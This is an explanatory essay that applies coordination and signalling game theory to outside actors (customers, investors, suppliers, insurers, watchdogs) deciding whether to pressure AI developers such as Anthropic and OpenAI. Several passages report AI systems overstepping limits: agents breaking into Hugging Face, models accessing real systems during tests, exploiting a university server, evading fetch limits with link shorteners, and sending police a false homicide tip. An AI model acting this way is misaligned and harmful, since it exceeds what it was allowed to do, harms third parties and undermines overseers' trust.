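# How outside actors coordinate against an AI developer whose intentions are uncertain

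## Who the outside actors are and what they must decide

An outside actor is anyone who can help or hurt an AI developer but does not control it. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, depend on many outside actors. Customers pay them, investors fund them, cloud companies rent them computing power, insurers may cover their risks, and researchers, journalists and campaigners watch what they do. When many outside actors withdraw support or apply pressure at about the same time, they take collective action, which economists who study currency crises and bank runs call an "attack".

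Outside actors have to choose without knowing the developer's type, meaning its intentions and its ability to withstand pressure, which the developer itself knows. Events in 2026 made that ignorance matter more. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without supervision) belonging to OpenAI broke into the software platform Hugging Face. According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), independent researchers then found further incidents that they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the warnings might also win the companies political influence and please investors. A customer reading such a warning cannot easily tell whether it is sincere or tactical.

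### What each actor can do, and what it can see

Customers have power over an AI developer because they can stop paying it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that the prospectus Anthropic filed before its stock market listing in November 2026 shows the company owing billions for computing capacity, while its customers can leave at any time. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts those commitments at $417 billion or more since late 2025, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. A mass departure would hurt quickly because the bills would stay the same. One customer leaving would not have that effect, which fits the observation in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a study of AI companies and international law, that "users have interest but no leverage".

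Users can try to gain influence by organising. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes how users of a Chinese companion chatbot responded to losing it. They organised boycotts, promoted hashtags, urged one another to post bad reviews of the provider's products at the same time, and complained to consumer-protection and telecommunications authorities. One user argued for continuing the boycott because they believed the provider was monitoring the scale of the reaction. The study does not establish whether the users' arguments affected anyone's decisions. Leaving is easy for a casual user but much harder for a firm that has built its own software around one model. Both can see how the product behaves, but not how the developer tested it or what the developer does with models it has not released.

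Investors can sell, refuse new money or vote. At Anthropic, voting gives them the least influence. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and that a trust whose members have no financial stake may appoint four of the seven directors. The founders' votes decide the other three seats, so outside shareholders cannot elect a director whom both the founders and the trust oppose. Investors have more influence when a company needs their money. They have also used their influence to protect a chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, pressure from investors and a revolt by employees brought him back within four days.

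A stock market listing gives investors more disclosures to read. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is candid, but it does not help investors judge whether Anthropic runs more risk than its rivals. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker in an interview about OpenAI that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because companies are "not required to make very much public".

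Suppliers have more leverage, since a developer cannot run its models without chips and data centres. In May 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceX agreed to lease computing capacity to Anthropic, and Musk wrote that it "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that the press release contained no such clause. But either side could cancel the lease on 90 days' notice, according to a regulatory filing cited in The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. Cancelling would cost SpaceX a lot of revenue. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity had arrived in December 2026.

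A supplier can also ask to examine the developer more closely. In posts reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, Musk said he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff before agreeing to the lease, to learn how they try to make the company's AI, Claude, good for humanity. Some suppliers also invest in the developer, resell its models or compete with it. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's backers. Google and Amazon also resell its models, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic names the big cloud companies as competitors. If Google cut Anthropic off, it would lose a large customer, a product to resell and some of the value of its Anthropic shares, but its own AI models might gain buyers.

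Insurers can refuse to cover a developer, or exclude AI from the policies they sell to others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to settle insurers' pending requests over such exclusions, and to require developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover for AI risks. If governments required that cover, an insurer's refusal could shut a developer out of public contracts. Refusing costs an insurer a premium but protects it from a very large claim whether or not other insurers refuse too, so it has less need than a customer to wait for others to act. But insurers have little information on which to base the decision. According to Brundage and colleagues, the details of how developers build and safeguard their systems remain largely opaque to insurers, as they do to users, investors and policymakers.

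Watchdogs, such as independent evaluators, journalists and campaign groups, give developers little support that they could withdraw. They can publish and protest. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a catalogue of disputes over AI, includes an activist's hunger strike against Anthropic. Evaluators may see more than anyone else outside the company, but usually on the company's terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers grant access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies.

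Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, model when a watchdog will investigate. An investigation has a cost c_I and always yields a correct recommendation. A watchdog that doesn't investigate guesses, and the guess is wrong with probability p_w. A correct recommendation earns a reputational benefit b_I, and a wrong one carries a penalty c_w. Investigating is therefore worthwhile when c_I is smaller than p_w(b_I + c_w), which is more likely when guesses are often wrong and the penalty for mistakes is high. This holds only if users act on the recommendations, because otherwise the watchdog bears the cost of investigating and earns nothing.

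### The decision as a game

Suppose each outside actor either acts against the developer or does not, and the developer gives way if enough of them act. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) sets out the payoffs for this kind of decision. Its intended applications were bank runs, currency attacks, debt crises and political change, so applying its payoffs to an AI developer extends them to a new setting.

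| | Enough others act, and the developer gives way | Too few act, and the developer carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider acts | 1 − c | −c |
| The outsider does not act | 0 | 0 |

The gain from a successful action counts as 1. The cost of acting, c, is the fraction of that gain an outsider loses by acting; several economists write it as r. The developer gives way, and the action succeeds, once the share of outside actors who withdraw reaches θ (theta), the developer's strength. An outsider who puts the probability of success at p expects p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c from acting and 0 from not acting. A customer who would lose 30% of the value of success by leaving should therefore leave if success is more than 30% likely.

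That probability depends on what the other actors do. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each actor, such that no actor could do better by changing only its own. Suppose, using invented figures, that c = 0.3 and θ = 0.4, and that everyone knows both. If everyone acts, the developer gives way and each actor gets 0.7, while an actor that held back would get 0. If no one acts, everyone gets 0, and an actor that acted alone would lose 0.3. Both are equilibria. Splits in between do not last, because if 60% act, the other 40% would gain by joining, and if 20% act, those 20% would do better to stop.

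Angeletos and colleagues find the same two equilibria, one in which every outsider withdraws and one in which none does, for every θ above 0 and up to 1. Below that range the developer would give way even if no one withdrew, and above it the developer would survive even if everyone did. Within it, every outsider could withdraw from one developer and none from an identical one, even with full information about both. A single threshold often appears only when each actor sees θ with a small private error.

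Contract terms can raise θ. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* describes an agreement that forbids its technology company signatories from denying service to particular government bodies or halting service under boycott pressure. Such a clause makes it harder for a company to give in, even if it wants to.

### When others' action encourages, and when it excuses

Actions are strategic complements when each outsider is more willing to act if others do. The payoff table has this property, and a cloud company that considers cutting off Anthropic is a plausible case. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that Anthropic has deliberately spread its computing over Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, which gives it some protection if one supplier leaves. A supplier that left alone would lose the income and probably lose the work to a competitor. If it expected the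 others to leave too, its departure could help decide the outcome. This effect is limited because, as suppliers leave, capacity grows scarcer and Anthropic has to pay more for what remains, so staying becomes more profitable for the rest.

Actions are strategic substitutes if an outsider becomes less willing to act when others do. The payoff table rules this out by giving 0 to anyone who does not act, even when the action succeeds. That assumption fits currency speculators, who profit from a devaluation only if they bet on it. It fits users of ChatGPT or Claude much less well, because a safer developer benefits all its users, including those who kept paying. If the lower left entry is changed from 0 to 1, a user who expects the campaign to succeed gets 1 by staying out and 1 − c by joining. Joining is then worthwhile only if that one user would decide whether the campaign succeeds.

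Consumer boycotts happen despite two obstacles described in *The Boycott Puzzle* (John and Klein, 2003), free riding and the small-agent problem. Esade's *Can individual consumers determine the success of a boycott?* defines free riders as people who do not take part but benefit if the boycott succeeds. It defines the small-agent problem as the difficulty facing the first people willing to boycott, who are too few to trouble the company.

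The best evidence that people treat others' participation as a substitute for their own comes from street protest. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, in *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, asked university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join a coming protest and how many others they expected. The day before, they gave a randomly chosen group accurate information about other people's plans. Students who raised their estimate of the turnout became less likely to go, and those who lowered it became more likely. Consumers may differ from student protesters. Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, cite a 2008 model by Diermeier and Van Mieghem in which each consumer decides whether to boycott based on how many others are doing so. Announcing a large number of participants could therefore discourage AI users from joining if they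 behave like the students, or recruit more of them if they behave like those consumers.

### Evidence, and knowing what others know

A prior is an actor's belief before new evidence arrives, and a posterior is its belief afterwards. For example, an investor might put the chance that a developer is hiding serious incidents at 20% before a researcher there resigns in protest. If such a resignation would happen at 60% of developers that hide incidents and at 15% of those that do not, the investor's posterior is 0.2 × 0.6 divided by (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15), or 50%. These figures are invented, but all the models use the same arithmetic.

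A private signal is evidence that only one actor sees. What Musk heard from Anthropic's staff was a private signal, even though the favourable conclusion soon appeared online. A public signal is evidence that everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees. The researcher Jacob Coxon sent one when he left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Lawmakers from both American parties responded, and anyone following the industry could assume that others had seen the post.

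Whether a fact is privately or commonly known matters because outsiders have to predict one another. Levin (2006), in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*, explains that people who need to coordinate must each consider what the others believe, and what they believe about everyone else's beliefs. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose two suppliers have each privately learned that a developer could not survive losing both of them. Neither knows that the other has found out, so each may stay for fear of leaving alone. If a newspaper prints the same fact, neither learns anything new about the developer, but both may now leave because the fact has become common knowledge.

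### Whether action would succeed, and whether it would be justified

The payoff table doesn't include whether the developer is dangerous. Whether an action succeeds depends on how many actors join and on θ, while whether it is justified depends on the developer's intentions and the harm it is likely to do. A small, careful company could collapse under a boycott that a large, reckless one would survive, much as a bank run can close a bank whose loans were sound. Success also doesn't show who was right. The investors and employees who wanted Altman back at OpenAI got their way in four days. Stokel-Walker writes that the dynamics behind his dismissal are still in dispute, although an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust and not to worries about AI safety.

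In a model by Balabanova and colleagues, a user who adopts a safe product gains b_U, one who adopts an unsafe product gains ε × b_U, where ε can be anything from 1 down to minus infinity, and one who refuses gets 0. A user who refuses a safe product therefore forgoes b_U. Refusing an unsafe product leaves the user better off only if ε is negative, since a product can be less safe than it should be and still be worth using. These payoffs leave out harm to anyone else. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, most of the victims might never have been customers, so a boycott could be justified even if every boycotter lost by it.

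A person's judgement of the developer can also favour a different action from their judgement of what others will do. An investor who thinks a developer is harmless may sell because others are selling, and a customer who thinks it is dangerous may stay because the campaign against it looks hopeless.

### The research that bears on the problem

The payoff table and most of the mathematics come from work on regime change games, in which a status quo falls if enough players act against it. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) surveys the wider family of games in which each player observes the situation with a small private error. These models include many attackers and an uncertain state θ, but economists using them seldom need to ask whether a currency peg deserved to fall.

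Political economists study dealings between activists, citizens and firms outside the market as "private politics", a term David Baron coined. Egorov and Harstad treat a boycott as a war of attrition, in which each side bears losses while hoping the other will concede first. Their examples include Shell, which gave in after two months of protest in 1995, during which sales at its German petrol stations fell by as much as 40%. Years of boycotts against Nestlé over infant formula, by contrast, brought no credible voluntary change and led governments to step in. Their model has only one activist, though, and does not rely on the firm hiding anything.

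Game models of AI governance include users, developers and regulators, and Balabanova and colleagues add the media. But each round of their game has one user, one developer, one commentator and one regulator, so the game does not address how many users must leave. *Trust or Check?* (2026) criticises earlier models for concentrating on developers and regulators and for treating a user's trust as a single decision to adopt. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) called the literature on collective action and AI "still young", and much of the work it reviewed concerned races between developers.

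Very little has been written about how many outsiders coordinate against one AI developer whose intentions are uncertain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a closely related problem, which is how the United States could persuade a rival state that it would not use powerful AI to threaten that state's survival. The rival is unsure of American capabilities and intentions and must decide whether to strike first. But it decides alone, so it doesn't have to consider whether enough others will join.

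## What a developer's type is and what can reveal it

A developer's type is whatever it knows about itself that outsiders don't know and that would change their decision about it. The two parts that matter most here are its intention, which is what it would do with its AI systems if nobody could stop it, and its strength, which is θ in the payoff table. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are only two possible intentions. A safe developer keeps its promises about dangerous systems even when it would gain by breaking them, and a dangerous developer breaks them as soon as it would gain by doing so.

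Outsiders can learn about a developer's strength without learning anything about its intentions. Anthropic's prospectus showed investors how exposed the company was to a loss of customers, but a dangerous company could have filed the same figures.

### Capability, carelessness and intention

A developer's capability, meaning what its models can do, is separate from its intentions. Whether those intentions are good or bad, its models may be weak or able to do great harm. Outsiders can test the models on sale, though not the unreleased ones, so they usually know more about a developer's capability than about its intentions. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported after 11 weeks at Anthropic that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it thought competitors could use it, according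 to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A safe developer with trade secrets and a dangerous developer would both do that, so outsiders learn little about Anthropic's intentions from the redaction.

Carelessness is harder to separate from intention. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. On that account, the company was careless but meant no harm. Carelessness is not strictly part of a developer's type, because a careless company does not know which mistake it is about to make. It can still do as much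 damage as malice, and a customer might reasonably leave over it. But pressure ought to work better on a careless developer that means well, since it will want to fix its procedures once someone points out the fault, while a dangerous developer will look for a way round them. The distinction is less clear when a company is careless because it chose not to spend money on safety.

Even an honest developer may not know its own future type. Managers leave, new investors arrive, and people change their minds. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that over the previous few months he had become convinced that investing in risk prevention was not enough and that AI companies also had to slow down. An outsider who had questioned him that spring and received a sincere answer would still have been wrong about what he would want by September.

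### When a signal separates the types

Suppose outsiders put the chance that a developer is dangerous at 20%, and the developer then publishes a promise to be careful. If safe and dangerous developers would all publish the same promise, the chance is still 20%. Economists call this pooling. If only safe developers would publish it, the chance falls to zero, and the promise has separated the types. Many real signals lie between these cases. If every safe developer would publish the promise and half of the dangerous ones would copy it, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.5 divided by (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 11%. How much outsiders learn therefore depends on what share of dangerous developers would copy the promise, and very little on how good it sounds.

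Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice to make, and it usually leads to pooling, where developers of different types say the same things. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear to shape regulation to the company's advantage. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, were sincere. Sacks and Albergotti were judging the same public statements, and both readings are plausible because either a sincere company or a scheming one could have made them.

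Anthropic's later proposal for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development met the same doubt. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic itself had said that a pause would hold only if the companies could credibly show that they had slowed.

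Cheap talk is sometimes informative. Patell and Guest argue that rival states can learn something from years of diplomatic contact if officials keep stressing the same aims. They call this evidence noisy because the rival knows the officials may be speaking strategically.

A signal is more informative if the developer gives something up to send it, but that alone doesn't separate safe developers from dangerous ones. Suppose a developer gains G from being trusted and loses k by sending the signal. It sends the signal if G is larger than k, so the signal separates the types only if G is larger than k for the safe developer and smaller than k for the dangerous one.

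### Four kinds of costly signal

Patell and Guest describe four kinds of costly signal, a classification they take from the political scientist Kai Quek. Their paper is about states reassuring one another, not about companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier applied the same four kinds to AI policy and included private companies among its cases. The developer examples in this table are illustrative, and some are adapted from CSET's.

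| Signal | When the developer pays | Whether its later conduct changes the cost | A developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test every model, with customers free to cancel their contracts if it does not |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | A large testing centre |
| Installment cost | Later | No | A binding ten-year contract to pay for monitoring of its data centres |
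| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers money by keeping its word | A deposit that a trustee returns if the developer keeps its promises |

Sunk costs are the most familiar of the four, but they are a poor choice in Patell and Guest's setting because any cost high enough to deter a dangerous developer also deters a safe one. In an invented example, being trusted is worth $6 billion to a safe developer in sales and investment. A dangerous developer earns the same $6 billion and gains another $4 billion by later doing what it promised not to do. If the testing centre costs $5 billion, the safe developer comes out $1 billion ahead and the dangerous one $5 billion ahead, so both build it and outsiders learn nothing. If it costs $8 billion, the safe developer would lose $2 billion and doesn't build it, while the dangerous one would still come out $2 billion ahead.

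Patell and Guest reach this result because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, since only the aggressive state goes on to dominate its rivals. An aggressive state will therefore do whatever a restrained state would do to be trusted, and wait. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer only if the dangerous type gains more from being trusted, which may not always be true of companies. A safe developer that expects to sell to the same customers for thirty years might value their trust more than a dangerous one that needs it for eighteen months. If the figures were reversed, so that trust was worth 10 to the safe developer and 6 to the dangerous one, a testing centre costing 8 would separate them, because only the safe developer would gain by building it.

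A signal can also work if it lowers the dangerous developer's payoff more than the safe one's. Suppose a long delay in training would lower the safe developer's payoff by 4 but the dangerous one's by 12, because the dangerous developer's whole plan depends on getting ahead of its rivals. Trust is still worth 6 to the safe developer and 10 to the dangerous one. The safe developer accepts the delay and the dangerous one does not, so outsiders can tell them apart.

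Installment costs fall due later, whatever the developer does in the meantime. In Quek's example of a military base on an ally's soil, building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost. Installment costs fail as signals of safety in the same way sunk costs do. A dangerous developer with 10 to gain will sign a contract to pay 1 a year for eight years, but a safe one with 6 to gain will not, because the total of 8 exceeds its gain.

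Tying hands works differently, because the developer loses something only if it breaks its word. In the example, the dangerous developer gains 4 by breaking its promise. If it would also lose 5 in cancelled contracts, it does better to keep the promise. Outsiders still don't know which type they are dealing with, but they have less reason to care, because both types now behave the same way.

A penalty makes a promise credible only if somebody would impose it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. A developer's customers might likewise overlook a broken promise that brought them a better model. Customers would also have to act together to punish a developer, so a promise backed by the threat of mass cancellation is only as credible as their ability to coordinate.

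Reducible costs avoid that problem. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters, which are expensive at once but reduce its losses if it goes to war. Patell and Guest describe the reverse case, in which a state puts assets in escrow and gets them back by showing restraint. An AI developer could deposit 5 with a trustee and lose it if it broke a promise. The penalty wouldn't depend on customers being angry enough to leave, but the trustee would have to be able to find out what the developer had done. Patell and Guest count escrow among the more promising signals but admit that such arrangements are unfamiliar and have little precedent.

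They also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared action impossible instead of expensive. For an AI developer, this could mean not building a model with some dangerous ability. Outsiders would then have to be sure that the known models lacked the ability and that there were no secret ones. Checking for secret models might require tracking large amounts of computing power, which customers and investors cannot do at present. The guarantee would also be incomplete, since a model without any obviously dangerous ability could still help researchers invent something dangerous.

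### When the stakes or the people change

Powerful AI makes all of this harder because of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem and the type shift problem. The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough today may be far too small later. The dangerous developer in the example kept its promise because it would gain 4 and lose 5 by breaking it. If its models become so capable that misusing them would gain 400, it will break the promise and accept the loss of 5. A deposit that looks enormous now could be trivial to a company that has come to dominate the economy. The people who were supposed to impose the penalty may also have lost the power to do so. Patell and Guest suggest that a state with an overwhelming advantage might stop caring how other states treat it, and a developer with that kind of advantage might no longer need its customers.

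The type shift problem is that a signal sent by a developer's current managers may not show how the developer will behave later. Standard signalling models assume that a type stays fixed, but a state's type can change because new people come to power or because the same people come to want different things. Patell and Guest add that nobody in government has experience of the power that such AI might confer, so rivals may assume the worst about how officials would behave once they had it. The same applies to company executives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, promised that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei had not explained how he would find this out, or why he would then stop. The promise depends on a judgement that Amodei has not yet had to make,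 and competitive pressure could be much stronger when he makes it.

These problems damage some signals more than others. A sunk cost can only reveal something about the developer, so it can become worthless as a signal if the developer's type changes. A deposit or penalty would restrain new managers as well as old ones, if it was still large enough to matter. Patell and Guest also see some value in regular contact, because it gives rivals fresh evidence that a state's aims have not changed.

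They reply that outsiders are uncertain, which makes reassurance easier. A rival state may doubt that overwhelming advantage from AI is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that it would use it to destroy other countries. Suppose a customer will leave a developer if the chance of its gaining overwhelming power and misusing it is more than 10%. A customer who is certain the developer will gain this power will stay only if the chance of bad intentions is no more than 10%. Another customer thinks there is a 50% chance that such power is possible and, if it is, a 40% chance that this developer would get it. That makes a 20% chance overall, so this customer will stay even if the chance of bad intentions is as high as 50%.

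Rivals may also expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case a commitment has to last only until they catch up. This could apply to AI companies, since Amodei says the leading American ones are rarely more than a few months apart, but Patell and Guest acknowledge that a small lead in AI could grow into a large one. Outsiders also become less reassured as they grow surer that powerful AI is near, so a developer that relied on their doubts would need stronger signals every year.

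### Three decisions by Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, which had been an attempt to tie its own hands. By June it was offering to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed this offer as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep. In November the organisers of a public statement against the company cited the February decision.

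A safe developer could also have dropped its commitments. Amodei argues that pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and only a 60% chance when someone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. A dangerous developer would give the same reasons and would be even more eager to drop the commitments. If 60% of safe developers and 90% of dangerous ones would have dropped them, someone who initially saw a 20% chance that the developer was dangerous should raise that to about 27%.

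Anthropic withdrew the commitments openly, which counts in its favour, since a dangerous developer might have preferred to leave them in place and break them in secret. But the episode weakens the case for tying hands as a method. Nine months later Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, so any damage the decision did to its reputation did not keep investors away.

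Anthropic's second decision was to report its models' misbehaviour. On 9 October 2026 its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of unintended action by Claude, some of them on websites run by American government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one model found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands there. It also reports that others submitted real forms on live websites, reached public data that normally carries a fee, or used link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic said the impact was minimal and that it published the report because it believed in being open about what its models do in testing.

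How much this disclosure reveals depends on whether the facts would have come out anyway. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* notes that the police issued their own press release on the morning of Anthropic's report. White House officials said the same day that they now required AI companies to notify parties affected by such incidents. Once Anthropic had told the police, a dangerous developer would have gained little by leaving the tip out of its report. Outsiders were much less likely to discover the link-shortening, so admitting to it is better evidence of candour, though it was also the least embarrassing item on the list.

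The report is more informative about carelessness. The false tip was submitted on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic apparently didn't know about the tip until September, so the delay doesn't suggest that it was hiding it. Anthropic has since restricted its models' internet access during tests, which either a careless developer with good intentions or a dangerous one that feared more embarrassment or regulation would do.

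On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect its weights, the files anyone would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks was a lot in a race where American companies are so close together. He also promised to extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

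This looks like the delay in the earlier example, which separated the types because it hurt the dangerous developer more, but the real delay may not have that effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure the forecasters think is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. If they are right, a developer that wanted dangerous capabilities as soon as possible would lose very little by copying the announcement, while one that cared mostly about its commercial lead might lose more.

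The same forecasters were more impressed by another of Amodei's commitments. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. They estimate that keeping to this throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The commitment would hinder a dangerous developer more than the pretraining delay does, but Amodei calls it an experiment, and Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt as safety work.

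Outsiders also have trouble confirming that the delay happened. Tech Trenches, a critic's blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining begins. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and even Tech Trenches thinks something must have moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk means the prospectus binds Anthropic more than the essay does. Another commenter described a case of the power shift problem, doubting that Amodei would fake a pause now, when he would lose trust for little gain, but thinking he might if superintelligence were only months away.

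It is also unclear whether the announcement cost Anthropic anything. Its shares rose 15.9% that day. Tech Trenches cautions that the essay may not have caused the rise, since funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock at that day's close, but concludes that investors did not expect six weeks to hurt the company. If the announcement did help the share price, any developer, safe or dangerous, would have been glad to make it. Tech Trenches contrasts it with a decision that gave up more, Anthropic's holding back of its Mythos model from February to June 2026, which Amodei later said had probably used up a large part of a lead of several months.

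An earlier slowdown by Anthropic drew a similar objection. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed slowdowns outsiders could predict and verify.

Proof that Anthropic was sincere would not satisfy other critics. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. They see the danger in what Anthropic is building and how fast, so a customer who agreed with them could have good reason to leave even a completely sincere developer.

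## The number who must act when each sees only part of the evidence

A customer who decides that a developer is dangerous still has to judge whether leaving would achieve anything. That depends on how much pressure the developer can withstand and how many others leave, and the customer is sure of neither. Economists have worked out what people in this position should do and tested the answer in laboratories, mostly on students playing for small sums.

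*Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) uses the payoffs in the payoff table, with very many outsiders who choose simultaneously and are each too small to affect the outcome alone.

In this version the defender's payoff from holding on is θ minus the share who attack, so θ measures willingness to hold on as well as ability. An AI developer determined to build something dangerous could therefore be harder to stop than a less determined one with the same money.

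Suppose c = 0.4, so that acting is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 40%, and everyone knows that θ is 0.7. There are two equilibria, one in which everyone acts and one in which nobody does, because the outsiders always succeed if they all act and one small outsider never succeeds alone. The same is true for any θ between 0 and 1. Vasconcelos and Touri (2025) prove a similar result for any finite number of players in *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations*. If each extra participant makes acting more rewarding, the only stable outcomes in which nobody chooses at random are that all act or that none do.

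### How small errors leave one answer

Now suppose that nobody knows θ exactly. A cloud company might judge a developer's strength from how promptly it pays its bills, and a large customer from how eagerly the developer's sales staff offer discounts. Each outsider's estimate, called its private signal, equals θ plus an error. The number σ (sigma) sets the size of the errors, and the function Ψ (psi) describes how they are spread, where Ψ(z) is the share of errors smaller than z times σ. Before seeing their signals, outsiders regard every value of θ as equally likely.

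Suppose every outsider acts if its signal is below some cutoff, x\*. A developer of strength θ then loses a share of its supporters equal to Ψ((x\* − θ)/σ). Stronger developers lose fewer supporters and can afford to lose more, so there is one strength, θ\*, at which the developer loses exactly as many as it can stand:

θ\* = Ψ((x\* − θ\*)/σ)

Developers weaker than θ\* give way and stronger ones carry on. An outsider whose signal is exactly x\* must be indifferent between acting and staying out, which means that it puts the chance of success at c. The action succeeds if θ is below θ\*, and for this outsider that is true whenever its error was larger than (x\* − θ\*)/σ. So:

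1 − Ψ((x\* − θ\*)/σ) = c

Both equations contain the same Ψ term, which the first sets equal to θ\*. Substituting θ\* for that term in the second gives 1 − θ\* = c, so θ\* = 1 − c. Putting this back into the first gives the cutoff, x\* = 1 − c + σΨ⁻¹(1 − c), where Ψ⁻¹(1 − c) is the value below which a share 1 − c of the errors fall, with errors measured in units of σ.

With c = 0.4, the developer gives way if θ is below 0.6. The signal below which an outsider acts also depends on the size of the errors. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) gives this cutoff as (1 + 2σ)(1 − c) − σ when errors are spread evenly between −σ and σ. If σ is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.62. An outsider whose signal is 0.62 knows that θ lies between 0.52 and 0.72. Since 0.08 of that 0.20 range is below 0.6, the chance of success is 40%, just enough to make acting worthwhile.

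| Developer's strength θ | Range of signals | Share with a signal below 0.62, who act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 100% | Gives way |
| 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 85% | Gives way |
| 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 35% | Carries on |
| 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 10% | Carries on |
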